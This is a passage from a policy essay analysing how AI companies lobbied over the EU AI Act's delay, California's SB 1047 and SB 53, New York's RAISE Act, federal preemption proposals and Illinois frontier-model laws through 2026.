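Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the Omnibus neither suspended nor deferred the duties for general-purpose models. It did give frontier developers some relief from other duties. Providers of chatbots and image generators already on the market got four more months to add the machine-readable marks. Developers that also sell AI for recruitment or similar uses benefit from the later high-risk dates.

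The Omnibus also removed a power that could have mattered to Meta. Under the original Act, the Commission could approve a code of practice by a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU. The Omnibus's recitals, the law's explanatory opening, state that such codes have limited legal effect. Following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a signatory complies. Removing the power makes it a little harder for the Code to become a binding standard for companies that refused it, though the AI Office can still use it for comparison.

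In other respects, supervision of frontier developers became stricter. The AI Office now has sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own or its corporate group's general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A developer that supplies both a model and a chatbot therefore deals mainly with one EU authority rather than 27 national ones. The developer may find this cheaper, but it loses the chance of having a lenient national regulator oversee the chatbot.

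The Omnibus was meant to simplify the rules, but it also added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, can apply to a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the high-risk rules excessive, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were more cosmetic than real and that Brussels had only bought itself time. That seems fair for the high-risk duties, most of which legislators postponed without rewriting. Machinery makers gained more than a delay, because the Omnibus took their products out of the Act's direct high-risk requirements and left the Commission to write corresponding ones under the EU's machinery law.

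### Who wanted the delay

European companies made the most prominent request for a delay. On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models. Mistral also prepared to comply, announcing a week later that it would sign the Code of Practice.

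American developers wanted a delay too, and made much of their case through trade associations. CCIA Europe, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, had called for a pause in June. Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson, whose government votes in the Council, called for one the same month.

The US government applied diplomatic and trade pressure. In April 2025 its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code. That August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory, which covered far more than AI rules. Shortly before the Commission published its proposal, the Financial Times reported that the Commission was considering a pause under heavy pressure from technology companies and Washington.

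The official explanation for the delay is that preparations were late. Companies were supposed to rely on technical standards to show that a high-risk system complied, but the European standards bodies had missed their deadline. According to the recitals to the Omnibus, this and the slow creation of national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance, a step due the previous August.

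The contents of the Omnibus fit this explanation fairly well. Legislators postponed the duties that depended on missing standards and authorities. They left the duties on AI models unchanged, even though the European companies had asked to postpone them and Washington had attacked the Code that accompanied them. If American pressure had determined the outcome, those duties would have been the most likely to be postponed.

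Politics still affected how the EU dealt with the problem. In July 2025 a Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause, and four and a half months later the Commission proposed one. The standards were late throughout that period. During it, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness guided the Commission, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. His call and the companies' letter probably made it easier for the Commission to choose a long delay over a quicker remedy such as interim guidance, though no public document establishes how much influence each had.

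The companies' complaint about uncertainty was justified where standards were missing. A manufacturer that had to certify a medical device without knowing what the test would be could spend money on the wrong preparations or postpone the product. According to the recitals, keeping the original date would have risked a significant rise in costs. The complaint is much weaker for frontier developers, who had a finished Code and a year without enforcement.

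*Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that many of the 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies Politico spoke to found the wider simplification drive slow, costly and complicated. Martynas Barysas of the employers' federation BusinessEurope complained of "inertia" in the working-level talks. A sample of 17 from several sectors reveals little about the cost of the AI Act in particular, but it does suggest that repeated revision adds costs, because a company that has prepared for one deadline must plan again when legislators move it.

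### Lobbying money and access

The most detailed figures on lobbying come from Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate influence. In October 2025 they added up the annual lobbying budgets that 733 digital companies and associations had declared in the EU's Transparency Register. The total was €151 million, about a third more than the €113 million they had counted in 2023. The ten companies that spent the most declared €49 million between them, including €10 million from Meta, the largest spender.

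Companies estimate these budgets themselves and report a single figure for all EU lobbying, so the register does not show how much they spent on the AI Act. The same companies also spend heavily on lobbying about competition law, data protection and online advertising. The increase coincides with the campaign for a delay, but this does not show that the money produced the delay.

Lobbying is cheap for a large company compared with the fines it could face. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, so its maximum fine under the 3 percent rule would be nearly $5 billion, roughly 400 times its declared annual lobbying budget in Brussels.

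Access is harder to measure than spending. A 2025 investigation by the same two groups, based on interviews with participants and lobbying papers, found that model providers had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting of the Code, while most of the roughly 1,000 other participants had fewer chances to speak. There were practical reasons to give providers more access, since they know how their models work and would have to carry out the measures. But it also gave them more opportunity to weaken the Code than the people it was meant to protect had to strengthen it.

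Companies also had a large part in writing the standards whose lateness later justified the delay. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55 percent of the 143 members of the European committee responsible for the standards worked for companies or consultancies, against 9 percent for civil society. This does not prove that companies slowed the work, and standards committees usually depend on industry experts.

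## The campaign against California's SB 1047 in 2024

The large American developers were a home industry in California, not foreign companies trying to keep a market as they were when the EU wrote the AI Act, so state legislators also had to consider whether a strict law would reduce jobs and tax revenue. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Developers, investors and trade associations campaigned against it, and Wiener rewrote much of it. Both houses passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

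### What the bill required

SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime.

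The bill began as a two-track system, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Before training a covered model, a developer would have to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. If so, the developer would certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. If not, it would have to put safeguards in place, including a means of shutting the model down, and test the model after training. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed abolishing the certification track, so that every covered model would carry the same duties, according to its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

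The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), imposed duties at each stage of a model's life cycle. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe a testing procedure, how the tests dealt with later modifications of the model, and when the developer would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol.

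Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. After release, it had to send the state a yearly outside audit, a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior executive, and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours. Companies that ran large computing clusters had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

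The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that only just met the bill's $100 million test, the maximum was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, how closely the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers.

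The whistleblower provisions became broader as the bill advanced. The final text protected employees who told the state about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that the privacy committee recommended the expansion in June, shortly after current and former OpenAI and Google employees complained that existing law mainly protected reports of illegal activity. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. He believed the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

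| Provision | March 2024 | June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million; or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Same, but the fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million |
| Standard | Reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, or work under safeguards | Reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
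| Certification | To the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury | Same | Statement to the attorney general, no perjury clause |
| Shutdown | Only for models without a safety determination | Covered models, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Outside audit | No fixed requirement | From 2028 | Yearly from 2026 |
| Civil penalty | Up to 10 percent of development cost, then 30 percent | Same | Same percentages of computing cost, only after harm or an imminent threat |
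| Protected whistleblowing | Violations | Violations | Violations and unreasonable risks |

### What the companies and investors wrote

Meta objected most strongly to the effect on open-weight models. In a June letter to Wiener, its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill imposed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required developers to meet standards that did not exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta had more to lose from limits on open-weight models than its rivals, since users had downloaded its Llama models more than 300 million times. Its complaint about standards was partly fair, because developers and governments were still working out how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Wiener answered a similar complaint by saying that a legislature would never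 pass anything if it waited for complete standards.

Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Microsoft also sent a long letter, and The Markup counted the company among the technology giants opposing the bill. None of the three companies said much about the whistleblower provisions, which would have been awkward to attack publicly that summer.

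OpenAI (2024) did not come out against the bill until 21 August, after Wiener had softened it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that federal agencies with the necessary expertise should handle weapons risks because these were a matter of national security. He warned that state agencies would compete with them for scarce specialists and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. He suggested that states could deal with deepfakes and bias in hiring, and help build data centres. Kwon supported the bill's aim and did not criticise any of its safety duties in detail. The bill required no licence, so it was lighter than the licensing regime Altman had urged on Congress in 2023.

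The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) held investments in nearly 100 AI companies. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, sent Wiener a 14-page letter on 2 August arguing that the bill was vague, would burden start-ups and open-source developers, and interfered unconstitutionally with trade between states. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter with more than 130 founders warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech".

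The trade associations TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill in the Assembly, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce later asked Newsom to veto it. Some critics had no large model business to protect. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which work on open-source software or AI, supported responsible development but asked Wiener to change the bill so that it would not harm open source.

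Anthropic took a middle position. In July it refused to support the bill as written and sent the legislature proposed amendments. On 21 August, the same day as Kwon's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. It expected companies like itself to be able to manage the compliance burden. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have had to comply, went a little further and wrote on X in late August that California should probably pass the bill.

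### Would companies have left California?

Y Combinator claimed that companies outside California would escape the bill, "creating a massive incentive to move this innovation out of California". OpenAI's Jason Kwon predicted that engineers would leave the state for opportunities elsewhere. He also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, who feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in the state. Neither OpenAI nor Andreessen Horowitz wrote that it would itself leave California. Predicting what others will do carries even less risk for a company than Altman's threat to leave the EU, because nobody can later ask the company to follow through.

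Wiener answered the investors on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He wrote that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, so a developer could avoid it only by giving up business in what he called the world's fifth largest economy. He repeated this to Lofgren in August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He also recalled that opponents of California's 2018 privacy law had predicted an exodus that did not happen.

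The bill did not contain the words Wiener relied on. It defined a developer by the model it trained, without mentioning where the developer was based or did business. Andreessen Horowitz pointed this out in its letter, and Wiener's amendments two weeks later did not fix it. Since courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its territory, the firm concluded that developers could avoid the bill by moving.

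That conclusion goes too far. A company in Texas that offers a model to Californians is acting in California, so a court could plausibly have applied the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases to it. The firm had a better case about the duties that applied before training, because a court might have hesitated to let California govern a training run in Texas. One sentence, of the kind New York's RAISE Act later included, would have made the bill's reach much clearer.

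Andreessen Horowitz also gave examples of companies that had already moved or expanded elsewhere. Tesla had moved its headquarters to Texas, and Apple was building a large campus in North Carolina. The firm added that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. These examples show that California can lose business, but they provide little evidence about a rule that applies based on where a product is sold. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, also cited by the firm, had moved to Houston to save costs and recruit staff, according to the headline of the article the firm cited. Moving can achieve both, but it would not have freed a company from duties attached to selling a model in California.

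The firm's last example was Apple and Meta, which had just withheld AI products from the EU. Companies withhold products when a law applies to them wherever they are based, so the example weakens the firm's claim that a developer could escape SB 1047 by moving. But it supports Lofgren's other fear, that some models would not be released in California. Withholding a model there would have been expensive for a company with many customers and most of its engineers in the state.

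### Start-ups, open source and prison

The complaint that SB 1047 would burden start-ups was reasonable in March. The bill then had no minimum cost and covered any model expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, so it would have covered steadily cheaper models as training methods improved. An amendment later limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which removed most of the problem. Andreessen Horowitz replied that several start-ups it funded had raised more than that, but the limit applied to the computing cost of a single model, not to the money a company had raised.

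The firm was right that the summer version of the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model on new data. This gap was smaller than it sounded, because fine-tuning triggered the duties only at 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $30 million if 10^26 operations cost about $100 million. The firm listed three existing models above that level, including Llama 3.1, but its figures were for the models' original training, not fine-tuning. It also claimed that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way, although the bill defined a developer as someone who trained or fine-tuned a model with enough computing power. The August amendments added a permanent $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

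The provision that most alarmed open-source developers was the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", because nobody can switch off a model that strangers have downloaded. Wiener insisted that the requirement had never applied to copies outside the developer's control. The June text was less clear. It limited the requirement to "controlled" derivatives but, as Andreessen Horowitz noticed, put no such limit on covered models. Wiener's reading was still the better one, because the bill classed even an unmodified copy as a derivative. The final text added the same limit for covered models, which made it wrong to claim that developers would have to shut down copies they did not control.

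The amendments did not resolve Meta's deeper concern. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer still had to consider what other people might do by fine-tuning the model or removing its safeguards. The final bill limited liability to harms that the developer's own model had caused or materially enabled, and it excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. But a company that can monitor and block its users can show reasonable care more easily than one that has published its model's weights. SB 1047 therefore put open-weight developers at some disadvantage, though it did not ban open-weight releases.

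No version of the bill would have sent developers to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", although Y Combinator claimed this in its letter. Until August the bill did require executives to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so a mistaken forecast would not qualify. Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully that executives who had to swear to uncertain risks would follow their lawyers' advice and list every conceivable danger, making the certificates less informative. The August amendments removed the perjury clause, though existing law on false documents still applied.

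Other opponents exaggerated the standard of proof. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, claimed that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models (R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*). Under the March text, a developer had to "reasonably exclude" dangerous abilities or, if it could not, use a second route to compliance. The journalist Garrison Lovely, defending the bill in *Lies and deception*, made the opposite error when he wrote that it had only ever required "reasonable assurance", a softer test than the March text's.

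Wiener also described his bill as narrower than it was. He wrote in July that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then followed. Anthropic read the same bill as allowing large penalties before any harm. The August amendments limited penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat, and there would have been little reason for that change if Wiener's description had already been true. Even the final text let the state ask a court for an order before any harm had occurred.

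### Who obtained the amendments

In its July letter, Anthropic (2024) had proposed instead that developers write and publish their own safety protocols, and that the state mostly punish dishonesty until a catastrophe happened. If one did, a developer whose poor protocol had contributed to it would share liability. The company argued that AI safety was too new a field for the state to know which precautions worked. It admitted that its own safety policy had proved ambiguous in many places when it first applied the policy to a product.

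| Anthropic's request in July | Final text |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Done, with some of its powers moved to an existing agency |
| Drop the perjury clause | Done |
| Drop uniform public prices for models and computing power | Done |
| Count the quality of the protocol in judging reasonable care | Done |
| Exempt fine-tuning below $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million minimum only |
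| Limit enforcement before any harm | Penalties limited, court orders still available |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Refused, 72 hours kept |
| Protect only whistleblowing about false statements or a breach of the protocol | Refused |

Anthropic called the result "halfway" between its proposal and the original, and the table supports this. But Anthropic was not solely responsible for the changes. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had also attacked the perjury clause, and Wiener had already told an audience at Y Combinator that he was open to dropping the Division. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that start-ups and larger companies had both complained about the pricing rule, and that the minimum for fine-tuning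 was meant to protect open source.

Some changes made the bill stricter. They moved the first outside audits up from 2028 to 2026 and required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions. Earlier drafts had required developers to send these documents only to the state.

The concessions won Wiener one cautious endorsement but did little to change the positions of his main opponents. OpenAI announced its opposition six days after the amendments. In a letter of 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems" in the bill's basic design. People who oppose any state-level regulation of frontier models have no reason to be satisfied by a better-drafted state law. Even Anthropic later became more critical of the bill. When it endorsed SB 53, the law that followed, it said that "prescriptive technical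 mandates" had plagued SB 1047.

### Newsom's veto

The campaign failed in the legislature, where the Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 9, according to Senator Wiener's office. Opponents then needed to persuade only Governor Gavin Newsom, who could veto it.

Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

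Newsom's first objection, that small models can also be dangerous, is an odd reason to have no law. The obvious remedy is to cover small models too, which the industry would have liked even less. The objection was a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but Newsom signed SB 53 with the same threshold a year later. His second objection resembles Aleph Alpha's case for regulating applications rather than models. It fits poorly with a bill about weapons and cyberattacks, where the danger comes from what a general model can do for any user.

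Newsom accepted only part of the companies' case. He wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act. He expressly disagreed with people who said California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security, which had been the main argument in OpenAI's letter. He mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies but did not say that any of them would leave.

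Lobbying fairly clearly affected the bill's text. Anthropic sent a detailed list of proposed changes on 23 July, and much of it was in the bill by mid-August. The effect of lobbying on the veto is much harder to establish. Newsom had warned against overregulation in May, before most of the letters arrived, so he may already have agreed with the companies. Lofgren, Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress had also urged him to veto the bill, and an ambitious governor might give their views more weight than Google's. The companies may have influenced those Democrats, in which case the lobbying worked indirectly.

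Industry opposition alone was probably not enough to cause the veto. Wiener had told Lofgren that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the legislature's other AI bills, yet Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills in the month before the veto. Those bills dealt with specific known risks and mostly left the development of frontier models alone. SB 1047 threatened the largest developers more directly, and it also had opponents whom a Democratic governor would find hard to dismiss as lobbyists. Newsom's veto message doesn't establish which of these mattered most, because a governor who had given way to the threat of lost jobs would have had good reason to give a different explanation.

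## Moving the decision from the states to Washington

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California and New York passed new laws for frontier developers. The companies lobbied to soften these laws, as they had before, and also tried to change who would regulate them. Google and OpenAI asked the federal government to override state rules. OpenAI also asked California to accept promises the company had made to other governments, and in 2026 it began promoting selected state laws as a national standard.

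### SB 53 and promises made elsewhere

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the California legislature, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom. His letter, which did not name the bill, proposed that California treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the Code and had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, test its models for national security risks.

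It was reasonable to ask California not to require the same paperwork twice, but California could not have enforced either commitment. A company can sign a code and then break it, and OpenAI could leave its voluntary agreement with CAISI at any time. The Code also requires developers to publish less than SB 53 does, so the public would have learned less about how they manage risk. Lehane also made a mild version of the 2024 exodus argument, warning against a liability regime that would push smaller developers out of the state.

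Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September. It would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. Meta did not endorse the bill before the vote, but called it a positive step after Newsom signed it. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) had reported in August that Meta, OpenAI and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

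The final law gave OpenAI only a small part of what it had asked for. California may accept a federal standard in place of its own rules on reporting safety incidents, if that standard is about as strict or stricter. Signing the European Code does not count as a substitute. Legislators made two other late changes that suited developers. They dropped a requirement for third-party audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million.

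### New York moves towards California

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed was considerably stricter than SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that lawmakers would replace much of the text.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | After the March 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Those with over $500 million in revenue |
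| Release of dangerous models | Ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

An early version of the bill also required third-party audits. Lawmakers removed that requirement because of industry opposition, according to an article in the newsletter Transformer reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026).

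Nathan Calvin, who worked on SB 1047 and is now general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, blames OpenAI for much of this. He told Politico (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*) that the company had weakened the New York law, largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's. Lehane did not dispute the method and called governors "incredibly important". He said Newsom and Hochul were particularly sensitive to the risk that a strict law would reduce their states' share of the AI economy. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions.

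The sequence of events in New York supports Lehane's account, even though lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence and governors have reason to play it down. Both houses had passed the strict text, and it changed only after it reached the governor. A company that loses in the legislature can still win by persuading the governor, as the opponents of SB 1047 had found a year earlier.

### The proposed ten-year moratorium

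The campaign for federal preemption began before either state law passed. In March 2025 companies answered a White House request for ideas for its AI Action Plan, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes several of the submissions. Google asked for "federal pre-emption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models" and a unified national framework in their place. OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state rules could undermine America's lead, and proposed a voluntary partnership between the government and the companies. Anthropic also wrote about competition with China, but it asked for more energy and for federal agencies that could test powerful models.

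In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the moratorium would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but not laws that made AI easier to use. It would therefore have blocked laws on much more than frontier models, such as those against discrimination by hiring software. LawAI, a legal research group, describes the plan as replacing the state laws with "essentially nothing".

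Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the moratorium as too blunt. Senators tried to save it by shortening it to five years, then voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from the bill. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because the compromise had already collapsed and even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it.

### The executive order of December 2025

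Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but gave up in December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Senate majority leader John Thune called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in".

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome state laws and deny some federal broadband money to states that kept them. He asked two other federal agencies to consider standards that might displace state rules, and his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress.

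A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, though Congress can override one and a court can strike one down. The order therefore mainly threatened states with lawsuits and lost funding. Hochul still signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January as planned.

### The federal bills of 2026

In March 2026, according to Biometric Update, the White House proposed that Congress displace state AI laws that imposed "undue burdens" and replace them with a minimally burdensome national standard. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning powers over data centres, and control of their own use of AI. They would lose the power to regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

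On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would displace state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum expects it to have the greatest effect on SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315. State laws on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, though a law that required changes to a chatbot's training would be harder to classify.

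Unlike the moratorium, this draft offered a substantial replacement for the state laws. Large developers would publish safety frameworks and report incidents, much as they do under those laws. Every six months, a licensed independent auditor would also check whether they complied and whether their precautions were adequate, which neither California nor New York requires. The draft was more lenient than New York's law on other points. It allowed 15 days for most incident reports and capped penalties for a continuing violation at $1 million per day.

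The draft pleased few people. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported opposition from trade unions and consumer advocates, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

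A week later the White House and Congress were discussing a different trade, which would place some limits on state AI laws in exchange for support for a children's online safety bill. There was no agreement or bill text yet, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). States also act through investigations under existing laws, and on the day of that report a coalition of them served a subpoena on OpenAI.

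In July Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. Its sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that went further. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

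| Proposal | State laws it would displace | What would replace them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws restricting AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, for ten years | Almost nothing | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | Nothing immediate | Signed; relies on lawsuits and funding conditions |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development and others with "undue burdens" | A minimally burdensome national standard | Recommendation to Congress |
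| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically on model development, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits every six months | Draft; source of the FRONTIER Act |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Duty of care and power to block unsafe models | Under negotiation in September |

The price of preemption rose with each failure. In 2025 its supporters offered the states' defenders next to nothing, and by September 2026 senators were considering stronger controls than any state had adopted. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*

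### Illinois and "reverse federalism"

With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI turned back to the states. Lehane told Politico in May 2026 that the company wanted several large states to copy one another's laws until they amounted to a national standard, a plan he calls "reverse federalism". He took the idea from data privacy, where the industry had secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress failed to pass a federal one. Privacy advocates regard those laws as giveaways to the industry, partly because they stop individuals from suing.

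OpenAI's first move in Illinois suggested that it wanted something similar for AI. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. According to PPC Land, the bill's central provision was a liability shield. If a frontier developer's model caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, the developer would not be liable as long as it had a public safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

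OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed SB 3261, which would have required safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for certain harms to children. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, asked two law professors about the bill's liability shield. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a company's liability for a highly dangerous activity does not usually depend on its state of mind, and that proving intent or recklessness would be very hard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would gain near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement.

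OpenAI changed its position in May, when its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the bill's liability shield. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that people had mistaken the company's silence on the shield for approval. That is hard to accept, since the shield was the bill's main provision. In April a spokesperson had told Wired that OpenAI liked the bill's approach, and had expressed no reservation about liability.

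OpenAI and Anthropic then both endorsed SB 315, the successor to SB 3261. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that the bill passed the Illinois House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law closely follows those in California and New York but adds a yearly independent audit of large developers. TechNet, the trade association that had fought SB 1047, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. According to Latham & Watkins, the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, which gives Congress time to act first.

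The audit requirement is the best evidence that OpenAI wanted more than the weakest possible rules. Calvin told Politico he would have expected the company to push for a copy of the New York and California laws without audits. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane announced support for four more California bills, including two on independent safety assessments and AI auditors. He said the company had changed its mind about some of them because of recent advances in capability.

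Yet OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a super PAC that wanted Congress to override the states. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, sees no contradiction, arguing that the constant in OpenAI's positions is "who holds the pen". This fits the record fairly well, since OpenAI opposed or tried to replace the California bills of 2024 and 2025 when others had written them, and promoted the resulting template once it could accept the text. The record also fits a simpler explanation, that a company that expects regulation anyway would rather have one set of rules than many, and takes whichever route is open.

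### Lawsuits against state laws

Elon Musk's xAI instead sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The company argued that the law violated the Constitution by exposing its trade secrets and compelling it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, in line with the executive order. In May the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. Addicting Info still presented Colorado as the test case in October.

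Neither suit concerns SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed these frontier laws, so challenging them would be awkward for both companies. xAI's trade-secret claim would also be weaker against these laws, which let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

### One national rule or several state ones

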